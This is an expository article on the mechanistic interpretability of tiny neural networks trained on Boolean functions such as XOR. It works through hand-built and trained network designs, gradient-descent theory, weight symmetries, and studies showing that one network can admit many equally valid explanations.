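# Mechanistic interpretability of small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean logic tasks

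## Boolean functions, small networks and three kinds of ground truth

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs, based on the numbers inside the network. Much of this research concerns large language models, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In a smaller body of work, researchers train a very small network on a task from elementary logic, such as deciding whether exactly one of two switches is on, and then try to explain exactly how the network does it. These tasks are trivial, but they are useful for checking interpretability methods because anyone can write down the full solution to the logic problem and compare a method's findings with it. How much that solution settles depends on exactly what the researcher knows in advance, which varies considerably between experiments.

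### Boolean functions

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns a 0 or a 1. With n inputs there are 2^n possible combinations, and a list of the output for every one of them, the truth table, describes the function completely. For two inputs the table has four rows:

| x1 | x2 | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 | x1 XOR x2 | x1 implies x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
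| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Parity extends XOR to more inputs and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Implication from x1 to x2 is 0 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. NOT flips one bit. NAND and NOR are the negations of AND and OR.

A Boolean function can also be written as a formula. A variable or its negation is a literal, an AND of literals is a clause, and an OR of clauses is a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF formula. Every Boolean function has a DNF formula, which can be built from its truth table by taking, for each row with output 1, the clause that is true only in that row, and joining these clauses with OR. For XOR this gives (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2). The same function also has other formulas, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting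 these networks. For example, Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, builds XOR as (x1 NAND x2) AND (x1 OR x2), which has the same truth table.

### Neurons, layers and training

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write this as h(i) = f(h(i−1)W(i) + b(i)), where h(0) is the input, W(i) holds the weights of layer i and b(i) its biases. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The raw output is called the logit. A threshold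 converts the logit to a yes or no, giving 1 if it is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. A perceptron in the narrow sense has no hidden layers, only one neuron with a threshold.

A trained network learns its weights instead of having them set by hand. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains that training means finding the parameters that minimise a cost function, or loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In its plain form the loss depends only on the outputs, so it does not favour a tidy arrangement of gates in the hidden layers.

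### What one neuron can do

A single ReLU neuron can compute x1 AND x2 as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. On the four rows of the truth table, the sum is −1, 0, 0 and 1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. With k inputs, the bias becomes −(k − 1), so the sum is positive only when every input is 1. Substituting 1 − x2 for x2 gives ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes x1 AND NOT x2.

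OR is harder for a ReLU neuron. The obvious attempt, ReLU(x1 + x2), gives 0, 1, 1, 2, and the last value is wrong. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, prove that no other choice of weights and bias works. An output of 0 on the first row requires the bias b to be zero or negative. An output of 1 on each of the middle rows requires both weights to equal 1 − b. The output on the last row is then 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2. A thresholded neuron can compute OR because its output depends only on whether the sum is above or below zero. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the four rows, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1. Implication works the same way, with x2 − x1 + 0.5.

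XOR defeats the thresholded neuron too. Suppose that one with weights w1 and w2 and bias b did compute it. The four rows of the table would then require:

- b < 0, for the input (0, 0)
- w2 + b ≥ 0, for the input (0, 1)
- w1 + b ≥ 0, for the input (1, 0)
- w1 + w2 + b < 0, for the input (1, 1)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0, and adding the outer two gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, so no such neuron exists. A single neuron divides the plane along a straight line, but the two inputs on which XOR is 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, so no line can separate them from the other two. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, credit the result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book, note that the best single line gets one of the four inputs wrong, and rightly warn against applying the result to networks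 with more layers.

One hidden layer is enough to compute XOR. With s = x1 + x2, the network computes ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1). The first hidden neuron counts the ones in the input, and the second is the AND neuron from above. The output subtracts twice the AND from the count, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 − 2 = 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. This is the two-input case of the parity module that Ghoukasian and Kratsios use.

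Barceló and colleagues prove that any Boolean circuit (a wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates) can be converted into an equivalent MLP in polynomial time. Their conversion replaces each AND and NOT with one ReLU neuron and rewrites OR in terms of those two. It adds neurons that copy a value wherever a wire would skip a layer, and sets the weights of connections absent from the circuit to zero. Bates's construction for DNF formulas needs only three ReLU layers, with one neuron per clause in the first. According to *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025), an arbitrary function of B bits takes a ReLU network of size on the order of 2^B, and that size cannot be reduced much. An MLP could still, in principle, run any logical algorithm a researcher proposes, but this does not establish that a particular trained network runs it.

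### What a truth table leaves open

The network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) also computes XOR with two hidden neurons, but it works differently from the counting network. Each hidden neuron detects one of the two inputs on which XOR is 1, and the output adds their activations, as in the DNF formula.

The two networks give the same outputs on all four rows, but they behave differently when a neuron is removed. Removing the AND neuron from the counting network leaves outputs of 0, 1, 1, 2, which is OR if values above 0.5 count as 1. Removing either neuron from the detector network leaves it responding to only one row. The networks also differ on inputs outside the table, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the counting network returns 1 and the detector network returns 0. Only experiments can show which of these designs, if either, gradient descent finds.

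So an explanation of a trained network has to go beyond its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require an explanation to state what algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. The "where" includes a mapping from the values of particular neurons to the 0s and 1s of the algorithm. On this view, two explanations that give the same algorithm but place it in different neurons are incompatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly divides the task into finding the part of the network responsible for a behaviour and then explaining the components of that part.

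That responsible part is a subcircuit, a chosen subset of the neurons and connections that researchers run with everything else removed. Most of the literature calls it a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, uses that word for components that interact causally across layers to produce a behaviour. The longer word avoids confusion with circuits of logic gates. Removing a component to see what breaks, as with the AND neuron above, is an ablation. Ablation is a special case of an intervention, in which the researcher sets a neuron's value during a run and observes what changes downstream. The value may be zero, an average, or (in an interchange intervention) the neuron's value on another input.

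All this is easiest when each neuron does one job, but often neurons do several. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, so no single label fits it. One possible cause is superposition, where a network represents or computes more features than it has neurons, which creates some interference between them. For example, a network can store three on/off features in two numbers by giving each feature an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Each feature's reading is how far the stored point lies along its arrow. With one feature on, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negatives to zero. With two features on, each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together.

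### Known target, known formula, known mechanism

A report that a method recovered the right answer from a toy network means little unless the reader knows what counted as the right answer. The literature uses three kinds of ground truth.

The weakest kind of ground truth is a known target, the truth table that the network was trained to reproduce. Comparing the network's outputs with the table shows whether training succeeded, but not whether an account of the hidden layer is correct, because the counting network and the detector network both match every row.

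A known formula is a stronger form of ground truth. The experimenter picks a formula, say (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) with six further inputs that play no part, and generates the labels from it. The formula gives a definite hypothesis about the network's intermediate steps. A hidden neuron that tracks x1 AND x2 and ignores the other eight inputs would be a striking match. But the labels depend only on the formula's truth table, which other formulas can share. For example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) and (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) agree on every row, so they produce the same labels. If a method reports an algorithm that differs from the generating formula, the method may be wrong, or the network may have learned another way to compute the function.

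Only a known mechanism removes that doubt, and researchers have one only when the network was built to a plan. Ordinary training gives them a known target and sometimes a known formula, but never a known mechanism. Bates computes the weights directly from the description of a machine to simulate, without training, so every weight has a known purpose. Ghoukasian and Kratsios infer a logical circuit from data, then compile it into a ReLU network and record which small group of neurons implements each gate. They caution that this record covers groups rather than individual neurons, holds only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1, and can be destroyed by further gradient training. More generally, a method that correctly identifies the gates in a built network might still fail on a trained one.

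### Why researchers use Boolean tasks anyway

Researchers use truth tables partly because they are convenient. A few lines of code can generate the whole table, and the labels are exact, without the mistakes and borderline cases found in labels for photographs or text. Ten inputs make 1,024 rows, so a researcher can test a network on every Boolean input instead of estimating its accuracy from a sample.

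The stronger reason is that the networks can be tiny, so one can try every candidate explanation of a given kind instead of trusting a search heuristic. This advantage disappears as networks grow. Barceló and colleagues consider whether one can change a network's output on a given input by flipping at most k of the input bits. A fast algorithm answers this for a perceptron, but for MLPs the problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows extremely quickly in the worst case. The number of subcircuits to search also grows quickly. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues analyze has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, which makes 18 connections and 262,144 ways to choose a subset of them. A computer can check that many quickly, but with five neurons in each hidden layer there are 40 connections and more than one trillion subsets.

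## What a handful of neurons learns for AND, OR and XOR

XOR is the smallest Boolean task that needs a hidden neuron. One or two hidden neurons are enough, and the network then has so few weights that a person can follow every number through it. Researchers have trained such networks since the 1980s, and gradient descent finds more than one design.

### Three ways to build XOR

The smallest design for XOR has one hidden neuron and computes x1 + x2 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The hidden neuron is the AND neuron, and the x1 + x2 outside it comes from a direct path, meaning weights that run straight from the inputs to the output. An ordinary MLP has no direct path, so the counting network uses a second hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2), which equals x1 + x2 on Boolean inputs because the sum is never negative.

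The detector network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), works without a direct path or biases. At most one neuron is active at a time, so the sum equals |x1 − x2|.

Thresholded neurons allow a design made of ordinary gates. One hidden neuron fires when x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, which is OR, and another fires when it is at least 1.5, which is AND. The output neuron fires when OR minus AND is at least 0.5. All three designs give the right answer on all four inputs:

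| x1, x2 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | x1 + x2 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) | Their sum | OR, AND | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The gate design subtracts AND once and the counting design subtracts it twice, because a thresholded OR stops at 1 while the count can reach 2. In both, the AND neuron makes the problem linearly separable, so a straight line, or a flat plane when there are three inputs, can divide the 1s from the 0s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden neurons could solve XOR if it had a third input that was 1 when the first two were both 1, which is the input the hidden neuron supplies.

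### The first trained networks

Gradient descent cannot train thresholded neurons, since a small change to a weight usually leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Rumelhart and colleagues instead used the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and calculated the correction to each hidden weight by passing the output error backwards through the network. A logistic neuron reaches 0 or 1 only with infinite weights, so they used 0.1 and 0.9 as targets. They also started from small random weights, because two hidden neurons that begin with identical weights receive identical corrections and stay identical.

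Rumelhart and colleagues' chapter gives the weights of one successful XOR network, which has one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output. It learned the solution after 558 passes through the four inputs. The hidden neuron has a bias of about 2.2 and receives −6.4 from each input, so it computes NOR, turning on only when both inputs are off. The output neuron has a bias of 6.3, which keeps it on by default, and receives −4.2 from each input and −9.4 from the hidden neuron. The hidden neuron turns it off for the input 00. The two direct weights together turn it off for 11, but one alone is too weak to do so. These weights give outputs of about 0.10, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.11 for 00, 01, 10 and 11, close to the targets. Rumelhart and colleagues had drawn a solution by hand with an AND neuron in the middle, and they described the trained network as a sort of mirror image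 of it.

This network has only one hidden neuron and four possible inputs, so its weights are enough to explain how it works, and intervening on it could add little. But one network's weights can't show how common its design is. Rumelhart and colleagues trained XOR networks hundreds of times, some with two hidden neurons and no direct path from input to output, but did not report how often each kind of solution appeared.

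Two runs failed in the same way, both with two hidden neurons. Whenever one input was on, it turned on both hidden neurons, and their effects on the output cancelled. The network answered 00 and 10 correctly but gave 0.5 for 01 and 11. Further training only made the weights larger. The network was in a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss although better settings exist elsewhere. Training with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.25 escaped it.

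Researchers have long disputed whether XOR has local minima. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) contrasts Hamey's claim that there are none with later work that found some. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in set-up. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) reviewed the earlier results and noted that one proof rules out such minima only while no neuron is saturated, that is, pushed by huge weights to the flat end of its curve. The failed 1986 runs, in which the weights kept growing, fit that exception. Mehta and colleagues then searched almost exhaustively for minima in small XOR networks with another smooth function, tanh, and a penalty on large weights, and they found bad minima. The number of minima grew quickly with the number of hidden neurons and fell as the penalty became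 stronger.

Two other networks from the 1986 chapter extend the XOR designs to longer inputs. For parity, the hidden neurons learned to count. In an idealised version, the first neuron turns on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. With two inputs, this is OR minus AND. The four-input network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained counted the zeros instead of the ones, which works equally well.

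The symmetry task is to decide whether a string of bits reads the same in both directions. For six bits, two hidden neurons were enough, which surprised the researchers. In one neuron, the weights on one half of the string were in the ratio 1:2:4, and the mirrored positions had the same weights with opposite sign. Each half therefore acts as a three-digit binary number, and the neuron receives the difference between the two. The second neuron has the same weights with all signs reversed. If the halves match, both neurons stay off and the output stays on. If they differ, one of the neurons comes on and turns the output off. For a string of two bits, this is the detector network with its answer inverted.

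### How gradient descent reaches XOR

Later theory explains why training usually succeeds, at least for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, considers inputs of d bits, each −1 or 1. The label is 1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they agree, and the other bits don't affect it. The neurons have no biases, and both layers train together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh random batch of examples.

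Each neuron has input weights w and one output weight a. The part of w that acts on the first two bits splits into a component along (1, −1) and a component along (1, 1). Inputs whose first two bits are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) have label 1, so the component along (1, −1), in either direction, is helpful when a is positive and harmful when a is negative. The reverse is true of the component along (1, 1).

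At first the network's output is close to zero, so the error on an example depends only on its label, and each neuron trains almost independently of the others. Glasgow pairs every input with the one that has both relevant bits flipped, which has the same label. If the neuron fires on both inputs, their contributions to the gradient for its first two weights cancel, and if it fires on neither, they contribute nothing. The remaining gradient comes from pairs in which the relevant bits decide whether the neuron fires. On average, a step of size η multiplies the helpful component by about 1 + 0.4η and the harmful one by about 1 − 0.4η, where 0.4 approximates 1/√(2π).

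The helpful component grows exponentially, but it starts at only about 1/√d of the length of a random neuron. This stage takes a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η. Glasgow proves that by the end of the stage, each of the four directions has at least a tenth of all the neurons pointing strongly along it.

After that, the neurons begin to interact. The larger a neuron's output weight, the faster its input weights grow, and vice versa, so the aligned neurons outgrow the others. The direction whose inputs have the largest remaining error grows fastest, which evens out the four directions. Glasgow's proof depends on training both layers, because with fixed output weights it could not rule out that unaligned neurons keep pace with the aligned ones.

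LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write out the smallest network that has this ideal form:

½·[ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)]

It gives 1 when the bits differ and −1 when they agree. The first two neurons are the detector network. The other two detect agreement, and the network needs them because without a bias nothing else could make the output negative. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) supports this account for XOR with no irrelevant bits. It models the network as four separate pathways, each active on exactly one input, and the loss curve calculated from this model closely matches that of ReLU networks trained from small weights.

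The result also holds, though less precisely, when the inputs are not bits. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, drew inputs from a bell curve, so many lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. Individual neurons grew at uneven rates but still formed four blocks of nearly equal strength along the same four directions. The predicted blocks appeared in simulations with 400 neurons and 600 inputs. Flipping 5% of the labels noticeably worsened test performance.

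These proofs do not show that detectors are the only solution. In the −1/1 coding, one neuron of the counting network needs a bias, so a theory of networks without biases excludes it. When biases are allowed, training can reach different solutions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained XOR networks with two ReLU neurons from random starting weights and found six solutions. These fall into two families that give the same outputs on the four XOR inputs but differ on other inputs.

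The proofs also assume many neurons. With only a few, success depends on the random initialization, because a ReLU neuron gets no gradient from an input on which it is inactive. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) examines a network with two neurons of positive output weight and two of negative. To succeed, the positive pair must cover both inputs labelled 1, meaning that at least one of the two neurons is active on each, and the negative pair must do the same for the inputs labelled −1. Each pair does so at the start with probability one half, so with probability at least 0.75 some input is left uncovered and training ends in a local minimum. With k neurons of each sign, the chance of full coverage is (1 − 2^(1−k))², which is 25% for k = 2 and above 99% for k = 10. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gives a similar bound for XOR-like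 clusters of points when the output signs are also random. Extra neurons therefore make training more reliable, even though the final solution does not need them.

All of this concerns networks with a single hidden layer. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), the same questions seem to be largely open for deeper ReLU networks.

### Why AND and OR constrain the hidden layer less

A network can learn AND without a hidden neuron that computes AND. For example, a single hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2), can count how many inputs are 1. If the output neuron subtracts 1.5 from that count and applies a threshold at zero, the network computes AND. If it subtracts 0.5 instead, the network computes OR. The hidden neuron is the same in both cases and computes neither gate.

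In a network that computes XOR, the hidden neurons cannot all simply relay a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If they did, the logit would also be such a sum, and the network could do no more than a single thresholded neuron, which cannot compute XOR. At least one hidden neuron must therefore be on for some rows of the truth table and off for others, though it need not act as a standard logic gate.

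The difference between the tasks depends on the threshold at the output. If the network has to output exactly 0 or 1 without a threshold, AND and OR, like XOR, need a hidden neuron that responds nonlinearly to its inputs. For any weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the outputs for 00 and 11 add up to the same total as those for 01 and 10. But AND requires totals of 1 and 0, and OR requires 1 and 2.

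Several results suggest that gradient descent learns a linear solution first when one exists. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies two ReLU neurons trained on a target that is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. Within a small number of steps, one neuron aligns with the target's direction and the other with the opposite direction. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, such a pair can pass the sum on unchanged, without forming a gate. Even on XOR-like data, *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) proves that the network behaves like a linear classifier after one training step. In high dimensions, this is enough to fit all the training examples, but the network does no better than chance on new ones. The neurons align with the XOR directions only later.

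LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this preference by adding to Glasgow's task a third bit that usually equals the label. Examples where the bit is right push the network towards using it, and the rarer ones where it is wrong push the other way. The net push favours the bit, giving it a head start over XOR by a factor of about √d. If the bit is almost always right, the network soon classifies most examples with confidence, so the remaining error shrinks and the XOR feature never grows. The network then misclassifies nearly every example where the bit is wrong. In simulations with ten neurons where the bit was wrong more often, some neurons learned XOR later, around step 500. The neurons then separated into one group for XOR and another for the shortcut, which the network kept.

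Networks do not always learn a linear solution when one exists. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, trained networks of 128 hidden neurons on the four XOR points with a third coordinate equal to +Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. Any Δ above zero makes the data linearly separable, but the networks still learned an XOR-type boundary whenever Δ was below about 0.82, because that solution was faster to learn. A neuron that fires on both points of one class receives a pull of strength Δ/2, since their XOR coordinates cancel, while a neuron that fires on a single point receives √(2 + Δ²)/4. The threshold is where the two are equal, at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. AND and OR networks therefore do not need intermediate gates, since their data is linearly separable, but they may still learn them.

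### Different weights, same mechanism

Two trained networks almost never have the same weights, but much of the difference doesn't change the function they compute. Hidden neurons can be reordered as long as each keeps its own connections, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled by any positive α. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by α and dividing its output weight by α leaves the function unchanged. For example, ½·ReLU(2x1 − 2x2) + 4·ReLU(¼x2 − ¼x1) is still the detector network. A training penalty on the squared weights removes most of this freedom to rescale, because it favours the scaling at which a neuron's input and output weights have equal overall size.

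Spare neurons give a network more ways to compute the same function. It can split one neuron into two copies that divide the output weight between them, or contain a group of neurons whose effects cancel. It can also contain a perfect AND neuron with an output weight of zero, which a researcher who looked only at activations might take for part of the mechanism. Theiss and colleagues compared networks by how similarly the hidden layer responds to each pair of inputs, a common measure in neuroscience. They found that networks computing exactly the same function could look almost unrelated, while networks computing different functions could look nearly alike.

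They also give an exact test for whether such changes can turn one ReLU network into another. Each neuron bends the function along the line where its input is zero. Two networks are equivalent if the total bend strength along each line matches and the linear remainder is the same. The detector network has a single bend, along x1 = x2, while the counting network has two, along x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, so no reordering, rescaling or duplication can convert one into the other.

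This test covers all inputs, including those between 0 and 1, which makes it too strict for some purposes. For example, ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 1) − 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) also computes XOR, with hidden values of 0, 1, 1, 3 and 0, 0, 0, 1 on the four Boolean inputs. It fails the test because it bends along different lines from the counting network. But removing the AND neuron leaves OR in both networks, and most people would say that they work the same way.

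In other cases the test may be too lenient. From ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z it follows that

x1 + x2 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2 − 2·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

for every possible input. The hidden neuron on the left computes AND and the one on the right computes NOR. Apart from the logistic function, these are the hand-drawn network of 1986 and the one that training produced. They are a single function on the whole plane, yet an explanation that says which gate each neuron computes, as Méloux and colleagues require, has to describe them differently.

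## Counting every explanation of an XOR network

Competing explanations can fit the same trained network, and Méloux and colleagues set out to count them. They trained small MLPs on two-input Boolean functions, listed every candidate explanation of a given kind, and applied the usual interpretability tests to each one. They wanted to know whether exactly one candidate would pass, a property they call identifiability. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

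Researchers rarely state that they expect a unique explanation, but they often write as if there is one. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" and "the curve circuit" from earlier papers. They set aside explanations that address different questions or describe a network at different levels of detail, since these don't conflict, and kept those that differ on the algorithm or its location in the network.

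### Two strategies and their tests

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain a network. In "where-then-what", the researcher finds a subcircuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then works out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. The names subcircuit-first and algorithm-first are easier to tell apart.

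The subcircuit-first strategy uses two tests, one for the subcircuit and one for its interpretation. The test for the subcircuit is circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. For a subcircuit S, a network g and a set of inputs X,

circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs x in X with S(x) = g(x)) / (number of inputs in X).

The XOR networks output real numbers, but their outputs are compared as bits, and any output above 0.5 counts as 1. A subcircuit with zero error is called a perfect subcircuit.

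The interpretation must be consistent. A mapping turns each neuron's activation into a 0 or a 1, usually with a threshold, and a gate label specifies how that bit depends on the bits of the neurons feeding it. The mapping is consistent if applying the gate to those input bits always gives the same bit as running the network up to the neuron and mapping its activation.

In the counting network, for example, the hidden neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. A cut at 0.5 makes this neuron OR, and a cut at 1.5 makes it AND, so either label fits this neuron on its own. The other hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is AND. If ReLU(x1 + x2) is OR, the output neuron can be "OR and not AND", and the interpretation succeeds. If ReLU(x1 + x2) is also AND, the interpretation fails, because both hidden neurons are 0 on the inputs 00 and 01, where the network's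 outputs differ, and no gate can produce two outputs from the same bits.

The algorithm-first strategy relies on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher runs the network on a "source" input and records the value of the neuron that supposedly carries some variable of the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on a "base" input, replacing the neuron's value with the recorded one, and makes the same substitution for the variable in the algorithm. IIA is the share of all base-source pairs on which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. The mapping is perfect if IIA is 1 for every variable in the algorithm. A variable may also occupy a group of neurons, which makes a mapping harder to find.

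### An interchange intervention by hand

Suppose the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) in the counting network represents the OR in the algorithm (x1 NAND x2) AND (x1 OR x2). Let the base input be 11 and the source input be 10.

OR is 1 on the source input, and NAND is 0 on the base input. With OR held at its source value, the algorithm returns 1 AND 0, which is 0.

In the network, the neuron's value on the source is 1, and the AND neuron's value on the base is also 1. The output neuron subtracts twice the AND neuron's value from the transplanted value and gets 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0 and matches the algorithm's output.

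Two inputs make four possible bases and four possible sources, so there are 16 pairs. In the table, each cell gives the network's raw output and then the algorithm's answer:

| Base | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00, 01 or 10 | 0; 0 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 2; 1 |
| 11 | −2; 0 | −1; 0 | −1; 0 | 0; 0 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the network's output matches the algorithm's answer on all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 1. The same check also gives an IIA of 1 when the AND neuron is taken to represent NAND, with high activation standing for 0. Without the threshold, six of the 16 raw outputs in the table would differ from the algorithm's answer.

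The detector network fails the test. Suppose that its neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) represents the OR. With base 00 and source 01, the algorithm returns 1, but the neuron is 0 on the source, so the network still outputs 0. The algorithm and the network agree on ten of the 16 pairs, which is an IIA of 62.5%. IIA can therefore distinguish two networks with identical truth tables.

### The explanations of one network

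The study's main example is the XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran each subcircuit on its own and found 85 that were perfect.

They then interpreted each perfect subcircuit layer by layer. For every neuron, they tried every way of splitting its activations into 0s and 1s and recorded each gate consistent with the split. The search branched when several gates fitted, and a branch ended when none did. They always counted the larger activations as 1, so that swapping the two labels could not inflate the total. On average, a perfect subcircuit had 535.8 interpretations, for a total of 45,543. An overview diagram in the same paper gives 25 instead, with no explanation of the difference.

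In the algorithm-first search, they tested only two candidate algorithms, (x1 NAND x2) AND (x1 OR x2) and (NOT x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x2). The second is the logic of the detector network. They found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each algorithm. They counted only what they call minimal mappings, using a criterion based on set inclusion to avoid counting nested versions of one mapping separately. So, by the standard of IIA, the network ran both algorithms, and at least one of them ran in many places.

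The numbers vary widely between networks. A second XOR network of the same size had fewer perfect subcircuits, 59, but 114,230 interpretations. For this network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation and are at most three operations deep, rather than just two hand-picked candidates. Only four had perfect mappings, 12 in total. IIA therefore ruled out most of the algorithms tested but left more than one.

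### Wider networks, more gates and different training

To see whether the example was a fluke, Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on the gates AND, OR, XOR and implication. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of equal width and one output for each gate it had to learn. Training stopped when the mean squared error fell below 0.001 per gate.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of subcircuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. This increase was not guaranteed, since a wider network could compute the gate with only a few of its neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one subcircuit interpretation.

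Most of these counts are lower bounds. The larger networks had too many subcircuits to check, so the search covered only those that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. It interpreted only the sparser perfect subcircuits it found, although larger subcircuits have more interpretations. It also excluded interpretations in which one gate occupies several neurons. However, the plot of these results leaves out networks for which the search found no valid mapping or interpretation, so it shows how many explanations a network has if it has any.

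Méloux and colleagues kept the hidden layers at three neurons and trained networks on one to six gates at once, with shared inputs and a separate output for each gate. They expected a network trained on more gates to have less spare capacity and to use a smaller part of itself for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates but did not change significantly after that. This is the best reason in the study to doubt that its largest counts apply to models that learn thousands of tasks. However, explanations did not become unique in these runs.

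Random variation in the inputs had a mixed effect. When Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise during training, the average counts changed as follows:

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect subcircuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per subcircuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| All interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Algorithms with a perfect mapping | 2.70 | 2.56 |
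| All perfect minimal mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Only the changes in the first three rows are statistically significant. Noise halved the number of circuits but multiplied the number of interpretations of each. The paper describes its standard set-up as noisy in the main text but noise-free in the appendix, so it is unclear which condition the runs with wider networks used. The networks in the table had about ten mappings each, far fewer than the 159 in the main example.

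The surplus explanations might also come from incomplete training, since a network that stops at a low but nonzero loss computes its gate only approximately. Méloux and colleagues varied the loss at which training stopped from 0.1 down to 0.000001 and found that longer training removed few of the explanations. At cutoffs of 0.00001 and below, somewhat fewer algorithms had a perfect mapping, but the number of mappings per algorithm did not change. In the subcircuit-first search, the counts were lower at a cutoff of 0.1 and otherwise stable.

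They also varied how often each of the four inputs appeared in training, across 100 runs. Networks trained on unequal frequencies had more perfect subcircuits and more interpretations overall, but there was no significant effect on the algorithm-first results. Even some untrained networks, whose random weights happened to compute a gate, had several valid explanations. An explanation that passes these tests is therefore not evidence that training produced the mechanism it describes.

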